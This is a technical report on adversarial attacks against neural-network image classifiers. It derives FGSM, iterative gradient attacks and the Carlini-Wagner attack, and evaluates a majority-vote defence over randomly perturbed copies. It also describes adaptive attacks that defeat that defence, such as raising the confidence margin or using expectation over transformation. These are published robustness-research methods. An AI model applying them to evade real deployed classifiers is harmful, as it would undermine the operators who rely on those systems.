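# Low-Distortion Adversarial Attacks on Majority-Vote Image Classifiers, and the Trade-off Between Attack Success and Perturbation Size

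## Adversarial examples, distortion, FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. The classifiers in this report are neural networks that sort images into a fixed set of classes. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recall in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that, on some photograph datasets, the altered images were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart.

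An adversarial attack has a success rate and a distortion, which is how much it changes the image. The success rate is only meaningful alongside the distortion, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can get any label. The trade-off between the two matters for defences that label an image by a majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies, since the vote corrects examples that only just cross into a wrong class. How far an example crosses depends on the attack that made it, and varies considerably between attacks.

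### Class regions and the attacker

Most of the experiments use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. An image is then a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and altering the image moves the point.

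For each point x, the network computes one score per class, called a logit and written Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves their order. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, describe the classifier as dividing the input space into regions, one per class, and an attack as moving a point from one region into another.

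The decision boundary is the surface between regions. For two neighbouring classes i and j, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) defines it as the set of points where the difference of the two scores, F(z) = fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z), equals zero. The gradient of F, the direction in which F grows fastest, is perpendicular to this surface. So is the shortest path from an image to the boundary, because moving the end point of a slanted path along the surface would shorten it. Several attacks therefore follow the gradient to leave a region with a small perturbation.

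An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked only with targeted attacks, because one can get an untargeted result by attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest success. The distortion needed depends heavily on the target. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed a mean distortion of 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. Anyone comparing distortions across papers therefore has to check first how the targets were chosen.

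Carlini and Wagner also assumed a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and can therefore compute gradients exactly. This assumption is reasonable because an attacker who can only submit images and read off labels can train a substitute network and attack that instead. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the original network too.

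### Norms and how to convert them

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with n values δ₁ to δₙ. Four measures of its size are in use:

- L0 counts the values that changed, however much they changed. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a change to all three colours of one pixel counts once.)
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
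- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- RMS distortion, the root mean square, is the L2 norm divided by √n. It gives a typical change per value and so does not grow merely because an image has more pixels.

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) reports distortion as RMS, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for MNIST and from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying the RMS by the square root of the number of values in an image gives the L2 norm. The paper's own attack, OptMargin, has an average RMS distortion of 0.158 on MNIST, which is an L2 norm of √784 × 0.158 = 4.42. On CIFAR-10 the average is 1.13, which is an L2 norm of √3,072 × 1.13 = 62.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.246 on the 0 to 1 scale.

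Their table is easy to misread because its CIFAR-10 figure is about seven times its MNIST figure, even though the L2 distortion for CIFAR-10 is eighteen times smaller on a common scale.

Carlini and Wagner describe the L2 distance in passing as "root-mean-square", but their formula does not divide by n, and their results are plain L2 norms on the 0 to 1 scale. Converting other results to this unit allows a rough comparison. He et al. ran the basic Carlini-Wagner attack on their own CIFAR-10 network and got an RMS distortion of 0.824, which converts to an L2 norm of 0.18, close to the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner found for the easiest target. On MNIST, the same conversion gives 2.05, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 1.36. The close match on CIFAR-10 is partly luck, because the networks differ and the 0.17 is slightly low: the network already misclassified about a fifth of the images, which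 counted as zero distortion.

L∞ and RMS relate simply. RMS can never exceed L∞, and it equals L∞ only when every value changes by the same amount.

None of these norms measures what a person would notice, so a low value is only a weak proxy for "hard to see". Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and they do not choose a best one. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) go further in *Walking on the Edge*, saying that none of the usual norms is appropriate for judging imperceptibility and that structural similarity, a more elaborate measure, also has limits.

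### Two different problems

Zhang and colleagues describe two problems, one of which an attacker tries to solve. In the table below, y is the true label, C(x′) is the label the network gives to x′, and J is the loss, which training reduces. For these networks J is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class, so a high loss means that this probability is low.

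| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-distortion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | a distortion limit ε | the requirement of a wrong label |
| To optimise | the loss, upwards | the distortion, downwards |
| In symbols | maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) ≠ y |
| Natural score | share of images misclassified at ε | average distortion |
| Examples | FGSM, IGSM, PGD | Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool |

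A fixed-budget attack can fail on a difficult image, and on an easy one it uses the whole budget even when a tenth might have been enough. A minimum-distortion attack continues until the label changes, then stops. Running a fixed-budget attack at many values of ε and keeping the smallest that works approximates a minimum-distortion attack. Zhang and colleagues found this approach effective but computationally demanding.

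Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the minimum-distortion problem still has no closed-form solution. Even the newer iterative solvers return only an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so a "minimum-distortion" attack aims for the smallest perturbation but may not find it.

### FGSM and its iterated versions

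The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It solves the fixed-budget problem under an L∞ limit, for a network that one pretends is linear. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i rises. Close to x,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker wants this sum as large as possible while keeping every |ηᵢ| at or below ε. The limit applies to each value separately, so the problem falls apart into n tiny ones: choose ηᵢ between −ε and ε to maximise gᵢηᵢ. The answer is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Put together,

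x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

and the predicted gain in loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, that is, ε‖g‖₁. One pass backwards through the network gives g, and one addition finishes the attack. For a targeted attack one takes the loss for the wanted class and subtracts.

This derivation also explains why FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. The gain from a pixel is linear in ηᵢ, so it is largest at an end of the allowed interval, however small the slope. A pixel with a thousandth of its neighbour's influence still gets the full ε, because under an L∞ limit, changing one pixel does not reduce the change allowed in the others. FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero, or if it is already at the end of the valid range and the change would push it outside.

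He et al. measured the average RMS distortion of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, it was 8.00, so essentially every value moved by the full amount. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it was 0.219. MNIST digits sit on a background of zeros, and pushing a pixel below zero has no effect once the program clips the image to valid values. If each pixel moved by either 0.3 or nothing, an average of 0.219 means that a little over half of them moved.

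If the limit is on the L2 norm instead, large changes count more than proportionally toward it. The best step under the linear approximation is then ε · g/‖g‖₂, which follows the gradient itself and changes each pixel in proportion to its influence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls an attack of this type fast gradient value.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought linearity explained more than their own attack. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a signed perturbation shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the largest single change stays at ε, so in high dimensions many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Random ±ε noise has an expected effect of zero, and with 784 equal weights its typical effect is 28 times smaller than that of the signed step.

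The early results fit the theory. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples has held up less well than FGSM itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise by splitting the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart into the stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The two images lay in different linear pieces, and the line between them crossed more changes of slope than a line in a random direction did. Carlini and Wagner, however, moved in a straight line from clean images to their own adversarial examples and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a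 function can change slope slightly many times and still be close to linear overall. But these changes mean that the gradient at the clean image only roughly predicts the network's output at a distance of ε.

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method, which later papers often call the iterative gradient sign method, IGSM:

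x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₖ + α · sign(gradient of J at x′ₖ) ).

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. They changed each pixel by α = 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 8 that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget, which leaves room for changes of direction. A pixel can move back if its gradient changes sign between steps, which is impossible with a single step.

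Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but accuracy then barely changed until ε = 32. Above that, it fell towards zero, but the noise was also destroying the image for human viewers. At every ε below 48, the iterated attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and with finer changes.

The gap between FGSM and its iterated version is wider for targeted attacks. For both methods, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. With random targets on MNIST, FGSM reached the target for 42% of images, with a mean L∞ distortion of 0.26 over the successes, while the iterated version reached it for every image, with a mean of 0.19. On ImageNet, the success rates were 2% and 99%. Changing ε in FGSM only moves the image along one line, so no ε works if that line misses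 the target region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues give one formula for both. The name in this context comes from Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes their addition as restarting the search from many points within the L∞ limit around each image, so that the result does not depend on a single starting point. An L2 version steps along the gradient scaled to unit length and projects the image back onto a ball of radius ε whenever it lands outside.

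The same attacks are also used for defence. In adversarial training, the designer generates adversarial examples against the current network during training and fits the network to their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with FGSM, cutting a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues recast adversarial training as a saddle-point problem, in which the attack maximises the loss and training minimises that maximum.

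### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-distortion problem of finding the smallest ‖δ‖₂ such that the network labels x + δ as the target t and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. The label condition is hard to optimise directly because the label jumps from one class to another, which leaves no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and searched for the best balance between penalty and distance. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach but redesigned its components.

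**The loss.** They wanted a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target, and they tried seven. The one they settled on compares logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), 0 ).

The inner difference is the strongest rival's lead over the target. f equals this lead while the target trails, and is zero once the target draws level or moves ahead. This function is called a hinge in machine learning.

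In the version of the search that Carlini and Wagner later adopted, the same hinge reached a random target for all MNIST images when applied to logits, but for only 44% when applied to probabilities. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with more distortion. The difference arises because a well-trained network gives a clean image's own class nearly all the probability, so the target's probability is almost flat near that image. They measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around clean images and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the loss outweighs the distance term. Logits change at a fairly steady rate between the two points, so one weight can work for the whole search.

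**The confidence parameter.** The final version of the loss replaces the zero with −κ:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Now f keeps falling after the target's logit matches the highest rival logit, and stops only when the target leads every rival by κ logits. The untargeted form, which He and colleagues use, is max( Z_y(x′) − max{Zⱼ(x′) : j ≠ y}, −κ ), where y is the true class. It reaches its minimum when some wrong class leads the true one by κ.

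**The change of variables.** Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Cutting them back after each step upsets optimisers with momentum, which carry speed over from earlier steps and do not expect the image to move under them. Clipping inside the objective has another fault: once a value has strayed well outside the range its gradient is zero, and it can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner avoid both by searching over a new variable w, with

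x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the optimiser can vary w without constraints.

**The weight.** The attack then minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

over w, using Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. The constant c sets the price of not yet having the target label. If c is too small, the distance term wins and the image stays about where it was. If it is very large, the attack succeeds but heads for the nearest drop in f with little regard for distance. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, and values above 1 always worked but with growing distortion. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds: after a failure it raises c, after a success it lowers it, and each trial is a complete optimisation. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps each when they compared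 loss functions. He and colleagues made do with 4 rounds of up to 1,000.

All this makes the attack slow. Carlini and Wagner report that it is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though it never takes more than a few minutes per image. It made the classifier output the requested label for every image they tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Gradient descent can still settle in a poor local minimum, so they also suggest running it from several random starting points.

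With κ = 0, the two terms of the objective leave the result just across the decision boundary. While the target class scores below another class, the hinge term pushes the image towards the target region. Once the scores are equal, the hinge's gradient is zero, and the distance term pulls the image straight back towards the original. The image then crosses back over the boundary, the hinge becomes active again, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues describe these oscillations and give them as one of the reasons the attack takes so long. The attack keeps the successful image closest to the original, in which the target class scores barely higher than the next class.

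Raising κ moves the adversarial example deeper into the wrong class's region. If v is the gradient of the target class's lead over its nearest rival, and the network is about linear near the boundary, the extra lead requires an extra L2 distance of roughly κ/‖v‖₂. He et al. call the attack OptBrittle when κ = 0 and OptStrong when κ = 40. On their normally trained networks, the average RMS distortion rose from 0.0732 with OptBrittle to 0.214 with OptStrong on MNIST, and from 0.824 to 2.86 on CIFAR-10, about threefold in both cases.

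Carlini and Wagner originally introduced κ to make examples that also fool a second network the attacker has not seen. With two MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, the share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, reaching that level required κ = 40.

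κ is measured in logits, whose scale varies between networks. Distillation of the kind Carlini and Wagner tested inflates them. The average sum of their absolute values was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, so a lead of 40 is large in the first and small in the second. κ = 40 therefore does not correspond to any particular distance into the wrong region, and a paper that reports κ without the resulting distortion omits the figure that readers can compare across networks.

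DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that also aims at low L2 distortion but needs less computation. At each step it treats the network as linear, finds the class whose approximate boundary is nearest, and moves the image to that boundary. It repeats this until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the distance to each candidate boundary as the difference between the two class scores divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. Carlini and Wagner measured DeepFool's mean L2 distortion at 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, against 1.36 and 0.17 for their own attack with the easiest target.

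### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a network classifies it as A or B using the logits Z_A = 24x₁ + 7x₂ − 15 and Z_B = 0. The network outputs A when Z_A is positive, so the decision boundary is the line 24x₁ + 7x₂ = 15. The image x = (0.6, 0.8) gives Z_A = 14.4 + 5.6 − 15 = 5, so the network outputs A, whose logit is 5 higher than B's.

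The gradient of Z_A is (24, 7) everywhere. Its L2 norm is √(576 + 49) = 25, and the absolute values of its components sum to 31.

FGSM raises the loss for class A by lowering Z_A. Both entries of the gradient of Z_A are positive, so FGSM lowers both pixels by ε, and Z_A drops by 31ε. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is 5/31 ≈ 0.161. The minimum L2 attack moves perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction −(24, 7)/25 = −(0.96, 0.28). Each unit of distance lowers Z_A by 25, so the attack needs a distance of 5/25 = 0.2, which gives the perturbation (−0.192, −0.056). DeepFool would find the same perturbation in one step because the linear approximation is exact here.

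| Attack | Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | Z_A − Z_B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (−0.100, −0.100) | 0.100 | 0.141 | 1.9, still class A |
| FGSM, smallest ε that reaches the boundary | (−0.161, −0.161) | 0.161 | 0.228 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | (−0.300, −0.300) | 0.300 | 0.424 | −4.3 |
| Minimum L2, κ = 0 | (−0.192, −0.056) | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Minimum L2, κ = 5 | (−0.384, −0.112) | 0.384 | 0.400 | −5 |

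A difference of zero is a tie, and any further movement in the same direction, however slight, makes the label B.

The perturbations in the second and fourth rows both end at the boundary, but at different points on it. The FGSM perturbation is smaller in L∞, at 0.161 against 0.192. It is larger in L2, at 0.228 against 0.200, because FGSM changes both pixels equally even though changing the second has less than a third of the effect of changing the first. Each attack has the smaller perturbation under the norm it was built for, so a claim of lower distortion needs to specify the norm.

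The FGSM rows also show the effect of a fixed budget. At ε = 0.1 the attack fails. At ε = 0.3 it moves the image 4.3 logits past the boundary, which is more than misclassification requires but makes the example far less fragile than the tie in the fourth row. The minimum L2 attack sets this margin deliberately through κ, and each extra logit adds 1/25 = 0.04 to the L2 distance.

In two dimensions, the L2 length of the signed step is at most √2 times that of the shortest step, and in this example it is 1.14 times. With n pixels, the ratio is √n · ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₁, where v is now the gradient of the linear score. The ratio is about 1.25 for 784 weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it approaches 28 if nearly all the influence is in a single pixel.

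## Classifying by majority vote over a region

A minimum-distortion attack produces an image that lies barely inside the wrong region, so a small change in almost any direction can move it back. Region-based classification, the defence that Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, therefore samples random points from a small cube around the image, runs the network on each point and returns the most common label. The usual method, which runs the network once on the image itself, is called point classification.

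### The measurement behind the defence

The idea came from an experiment on a single image, a digit 0 picked at random from the MNIST test set. Cao and Gong attacked it with three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimise the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. They aimed each version at all nine wrong digits, producing 27 adversarial examples. They then drew 10,000 random points around the original and around each adversarial example, varying each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, and counted the labels the network gave these points.

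The network classified almost all the points around the original as 0. For most of the adversarial examples, it also classified a majority of the surrounding points as 0, even though it gave the example itself a different label. The true label of these examples could therefore still be recovered from their neighbourhoods.

One digit is weak evidence, and "most" allows for exceptions, but the experiment was only meant to motivate the defence. The defence was then tested on 100 images from each dataset.

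### The voting rule

Let C be the point classifier and R₁, R₂ and so on the regions that it assigns to the classes. The cube around an image x is

B(x, r) = { y : |yⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ r and 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ 1 for every j }.

The radius r is the largest change to any one pixel value. Cao and Gong call it the length of the cube, but each side is 2r long unless the valid pixel range shortens it. On MNIST, this happens for nearly every pixel. A background pixel has the value 0 and can only increase, so with r = 0.3 a typical random copy shows the digit on a speckled grey background with an average brightness of 0.15.

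Aᵢ(x, r) is the volume of the part of the cube that lies in region Rᵢ. Region-based classification gives x the label i with the largest Aᵢ(x, r). The winning class does not need to fill more than half of the cube.

Nobody can compute these volumes exactly, because the regions have irregular shapes in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the defence estimates them. It draws m points uniformly from the cube, counts the number aᵢ that the network labels i, and returns the class with the largest count. With the defence's setting of m = 1,000, the standard error of a class's estimated share is at most √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The sampled vote is therefore likely to differ from the exact rule only when two classes hold nearly equal shares of the cube. Labelling an image this way takes 1,000 runs of the network instead of one.

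The defence does not change the network, so an operator can add it to a classifier already in use. Cao and Gong contrast this with earlier defences that randomly altered each input once and required the same kind of alteration during training.

The method came without a proof that it withstands every attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) lists it among the heuristic defences for that reason, and *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats it as an early, empirical form of randomised smoothing, the family of voting methods for which researchers later found such proofs.

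### Choosing r

If r is too small, the cube around an adversarial example may not reach the true class's region at all. If r is too large, the cubes around clean images spill into wrong regions and the vote starts to make mistakes of its own. Cao and Gong look for the largest r that does no harm to clean images, since a larger cube forces an attacker to move further from the boundary. The search uses 5,000 validation images that they held back from training:

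1. Measure the accuracy of the point classifier on the validation images.
2. Start with r = 0 and measure the accuracy of the vote.
3. While the vote is at least as accurate as the point classifier, raise r by 0.01 and measure again.
4. When the vote falls behind, go back one step and keep that r.

The search uses no adversarial examples, because a defender may not have the ones that an attacker will use.

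On MNIST, the vote was slightly more accurate than the point classifier for small r, and its accuracy began to fall around 0.3, so the search returned r = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the search returned r = 0.02, about 5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The stopping rule is strict, since a net loss of one image in 5,000 ends the search. The step of 0.01 is also coarse for CIFAR-10, where r = 0.01 and 0.02 passed and 0.03 failed. A finer step might have given a cube up to 50% wider.

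On the test images, the vote had the same accuracy as the point classifier, 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. That depends on fitting the radius r to the network. He and colleagues used the same two radii on their own networks, with 100 points per vote, and tested 100 clean images from each dataset. Accuracy stayed at 99% on MNIST but fell from 96% to 93% on CIFAR-10. A drop of three images is weak evidence, but a radius that preserves accuracy on one network may well reduce it on another.

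### Results against existing targeted attacks

For each dataset, Cao and Gong took 100 test images that the point classifier labelled correctly and aimed each attack at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per attack. They computed every adversarial example against the point classifier and then tested it on the majority-vote classifier, because the vote, like a single label, has no useful gradient.

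Two of the attacks minimize the number of pixels they change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly selects the one or two pixels most likely to move the image towards the target and changes them by a constant amount. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack starts with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributes little, until too few free pixels remain for the L2 attack to succeed. In the table, "noise" is the average distortion of the examples that fooled the point classifier, measured in the norm named beside the attack.

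| Targeted attack | MNIST: noise | Success, point | Success, vote | CIFAR-10: noise | Success, point | Success, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA (L0) | 72.3 | 100% | 53% | 79.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 18.8 | 100% | 19.1% | 30.5 | 100% | 6.3% |
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.276 | 38% | 11% | 0.024 | 72% | 50% |
| IGSM (L∞) | 0.183 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 100% | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.188 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.007 | 100% | 2.7% |
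| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 2.01 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.192 | 100% | 2.6% |

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack beat every other defence in the comparison, but against the majority vote it reached its target in only about two of 900 attempts on MNIST and 23 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attacks still succeeded 100% of the time against adversarial training and defensive distillation, which also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. However, the other defences were weak. The adversarial training used DeepFool examples, and the comparison left out the stronger method of Madry and colleagues because it substantially reduces clean accuracy.

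Under the majority vote, the ranking of the attacks nearly reverses. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changes about a quarter as many MNIST pixels as JSMA and succeeds against the vote 19.1% of the time, compared with 53% for JSMA. On CIFAR-10, FGSM uses more than three times the L∞ noise of the Carlini-Wagner attack and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 2.7%. These figures understate how well FGSM examples survive the vote, because FGSM often fails to produce an example at all. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the point classifier, 29% survived the vote on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10.

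Cao and Gong speculate that an example with more noise tends to lie further from the boundary, where it is harder for the vote to correct. Noise size cannot be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10, IGSM and the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack add almost the same amount, 0.008 and 0.007, yet IGSM's examples survive the vote about ten times as often. The step size may be responsible. IGSM changes each value in steps of 1/256, and one step on all 3,072 values covers an L2 distance of 0.217, more than the average perturbation of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. An attack with steps that long can easily land well past the boundary. On MNIST, where the same step is tiny compared with the distance to cover, IGSM has no such advantage.

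### Attacks adapted to the vote

Cao and Gong assumed an attacker who knows the network, r, and m. They tried two ways of using this knowledge to push the adversarial example deeper into the wrong region.

One way to defeat the vote is to raise κ, the lead in logits that the Carlini-Wagner attack requires for the target class, though this increases the noise. On MNIST, the targeted L2 attack reached 100% success against the vote at κ of about 20, with 70% more noise on average than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, it also reached 100%, with 100% more noise.

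The other is to take a finished adversarial example x + δ and stretch its perturbation, giving

x″ = x + (1 + α)δ,

with any value outside the valid range cut back to 0 or 1. With α = 1 the perturbation is twice as long, apart from that clipping.

Stretching worked less well than raising κ. On MNIST, the best version, based on the L2 attack, reached 50% success with 25% more noise and peaked at 64% with α = 1. On CIFAR-10, the best version, based on the L∞ attack, reached 50% with α = 0.75 and peaked at 85% with α = 1.8. Success fell when α increased past the peak.

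Stretching the perturbation moderately moves the image further into the target class's region, so more of the surrounding cube lies in that region. Stretching it too far carries the image out the other side into a third class's region, and the vote returns that class's label. The success rate of targeted attacks therefore falls, although an untargeted attack would still succeed because the label is wrong.

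Raising κ avoids much of this problem because the optimiser runs a new search for each κ and can find a different direction. Stretching a perturbation keeps its original direction, which gave the shortest path across the boundary but may not lead towards the middle of the target's region.

Neither method optimises against the vote itself. Sharad, Truong and colleagues did so in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), an independent test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Region-based classification held up well against attackers who knew the network but not the defence. To test it against attackers who knew both, the researchers used two techniques. Expectation over transformation optimises the average result over many random draws, so the example does not depend on any particular draw. Backward pass differentiable approximation replaces a step that has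 no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when the attack computes gradients. These attacks defeated region-based classification and the two other randomised defences in the study. However, more randomness forced the attacks to use more iterations or larger perturbations, which Sharad and colleagues regard as a positive but limited effect.

### The argument that survivors are conspicuous

Cao and Gong did not claim to eliminate adversarial examples. They counted a defence as effective against an attack if it lowered that attack's success rate. Their case for the vote as a practical defence rests on a longer argument, spread over the paper, which runs roughly as follows:

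1. Attacks that minimise distortion leave their examples close to the decision boundary.
2. The vote returns the true label for examples close to the boundary.
3. An example that survives the vote therefore needs more noise.
4. That extra noise either changes what the image really shows, so that it is no longer an adversarial example, or makes the example easy to detect.

If all four hold, somebody will notice any adversarial example that fools the vote. The targeted results fit this argument well, but the untargeted results, from the same 100 images per dataset, fit it less well.

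For most untargeted attacks, Cao and Gong reused the nine targeted examples for each image and counted a success if at least one of them worked. DeepFool, which needs no target, ran directly. All these attacks succeeded on every image against the point classifier. Against the vote they did as follows:

| Untargeted success against the vote | JSMA | C-W L0 | FGSM | IGSM | C-W L∞ | C-W L2 | DeepFool |
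|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 95% | 80% | 18% | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 41% | 100% | 85% | 17% | 16% | 20% |

Having nine chances per image explains some of the increase over the targeted figures, but not all of it on MNIST. The targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack reached its target about twice in 900 attempts, so at most two of the 100 images could have yielded a targeted success, yet the untargeted attack succeeded on 19. On the other 17 or so, the vote must have returned a wrong label that was not the target. The 0.2% success rate therefore means that the vote did not return the attacker's chosen label in the remaining 99.8% of attempts, not that it recovered the true label, which is harder.

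He and colleagues directly measured how often the vote recovered the true label, using one untargeted example per image and 100 points per vote. On their normally trained networks, the vote labelled 95% of the κ = 0 examples correctly on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. The claim that the vote corrects minimum-distortion examples is therefore true of most of them, but not of a sizeable minority on colour images. The vote helped little against FGSM at a fixed budget. Accuracy went from 9% to 16% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 17% to 16% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

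FGSM, one of the oldest and least computationally demanding attacks in the field, is also the strongest evidence against the claim that survivors need a lot of noise. In Cao and Gong's own CIFAR-10 results, the untargeted version, with a search over ε and the target, beat the vote on all 100 images with an average L∞ noise of 0.0079, compared with 0.0065 against the point classifier. These averages are comparable because both cover the same 100 images. Where the vote corrects some images, the average covers only the survivors and can mislead. A change of 0.0079 is about two levels out of 255, while the defence itself changes each value by up to five levels when it makes its random copies.

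The MNIST results support the argument better. FGSM succeeded on 80% of the images, and its successful examples had an average L∞ noise of 0.288, more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

The extra noise for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack also depends on how the attacker chooses κ. The increases of 70% and 100% come from using one κ for all images, high enough for the most stubborn of them, and on the rest much of that noise is wasted. Cao and Gong also tried a combined attack that runs many values of κ up to 40 and keeps, for each image, the closest example that fools the vote. It needs nothing that their assumed attacker lacks, because anyone who knows the network and r can run the vote at home. It succeeded every time, at these average L2 distortions:

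| | Point classifier | Vote | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 2.01 | 2.65 | 32% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.35 | 1.58 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.18 | 0.26 | about 45% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.11 | 0.19 | about 70% |

Adversarial examples need more noise to survive the vote, but on MNIST the increase is less than half of what the results at a fixed κ suggest. On CIFAR-10, the vote barely improves on defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken. The targeted combined attack needed a distortion of 0.26 against the vote and 0.25 against distillation.

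Cao and Gong use pictures of MNIST digits to support the remaining claim, that the extra noise spoils the example. With κ = 20, they found that a significant number of the images no longer had their original true label or were hard to recognise, among them a 2 with target 9, a 4 with target 0 and a 9 with target 1. With α = 1, one image of a 5 was hardly readable as a 5. They conclude that the real success rates of these attacks are lower than the measured ones. This conclusion is right but limited, because they judged the images by eye and gave no corrected rate.

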